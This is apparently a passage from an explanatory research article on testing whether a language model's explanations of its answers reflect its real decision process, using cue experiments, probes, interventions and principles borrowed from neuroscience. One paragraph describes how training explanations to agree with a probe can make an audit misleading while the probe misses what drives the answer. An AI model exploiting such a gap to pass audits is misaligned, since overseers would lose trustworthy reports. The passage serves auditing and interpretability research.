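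| First model, trained cues | First model, new cues | Second model, new cues | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The first model learned to report particular cues |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Both learned a general theory of how the first model behaves |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | The first model may be using internal information the second lacks |

The new cues have to differ in kind from the trained ones, because rewording the expert's sentence would test much less. The last result could also arise because the first model was better at the task from the start. The researcher can check this by having both models report on the second model's decisions instead. Even then, only an intervention that holds the answer fixed can show that the reports depend on the same H.

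Another test changes the model's decision process after the report training. The researcher fine-tunes the model on answers alone until it stops following experts, then measures the expert's effect on the answers again to confirm the change. If the model still credits the expert as often in its explanations, they probably reflect what it learned earlier about itself. If it credits the expert less, and its reports about other cues stay accurate, this is evidence that its explanations reflect the current process.

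Training can also make the measurement misleading. If a developer rewards explanations for agreeing with a probe, a high correlation between the two shows only that the training worked, and the probe may still measure something that doesn't drive the answer. An auditor should use a probe and interventions that the developer hasn't trained against, and repeat the audit after any substantial retraining.

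Developers could still have good reason to train a model to report its reasons. People also learn how to describe their own motives, and a trained report that passes these tests is more useful than an untrained one that fails them. Researchers should limit their conclusions to the kinds of cause and the version of the model they tested.

### What carries over from neuroscience

Large samples, held-out data and matched nulls are as useful for networks as for brains. So is much of the reasoning that neuroscientists have developed to infer mechanisms from measurements. Hu and colleagues set out this reasoning as principles, none of which requires a shared anatomy or a population of subjects.

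Neuroscientists treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of an animal's task after excluding all the individually selective neurons. Someone who finds a neuron in an AI model that seems to represent expert advice should likewise remove it and check whether a probe can still recover the expert's recommendation. If it can, the neuron is at most part of the relevant unit.

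The principles distinguish between information that is represented and information that is used. They also distinguish between whether a component has a causal effect and what its role is. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing probably disturbs other circuits as well, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region does.

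To test a feature's role in a network, the researcher has to predict how the answer will change and when it will barely change. Suppose a feature represents the expert's recommendation of (B). Increasing its activation should make (B) more likely without making (D) more likely, and should have little effect when the question asks for the capital of France and offers no options. A feature that only makes the model less certain would produce a different pattern.

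The researcher next works out how the components depend on one another, for example whether the explanation depends on the expert feature directly or only through the answer. The researcher then looks for what stays the same across prompts, seeds and models, and uses the result to reconsider the original unit. If individual features change with each autoencoder but the subspace they occupy doesn't, the subspace is the better choice for H. At every stage, a conclusion that depends on one probe or one neutral sentence is weaker than one that still holds when the measurement method changes.

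Hu and colleagues support these principles with past cases from both fields, but they don't test whether following the principles leads to more accurate conclusions. They also warn against assuming that a mechanism found in a model exists outside it. Finding that a model's explanations depend on its earlier decisions would therefore suggest a hypothesis about how people explain themselves, but psychologists would have to test it on people.
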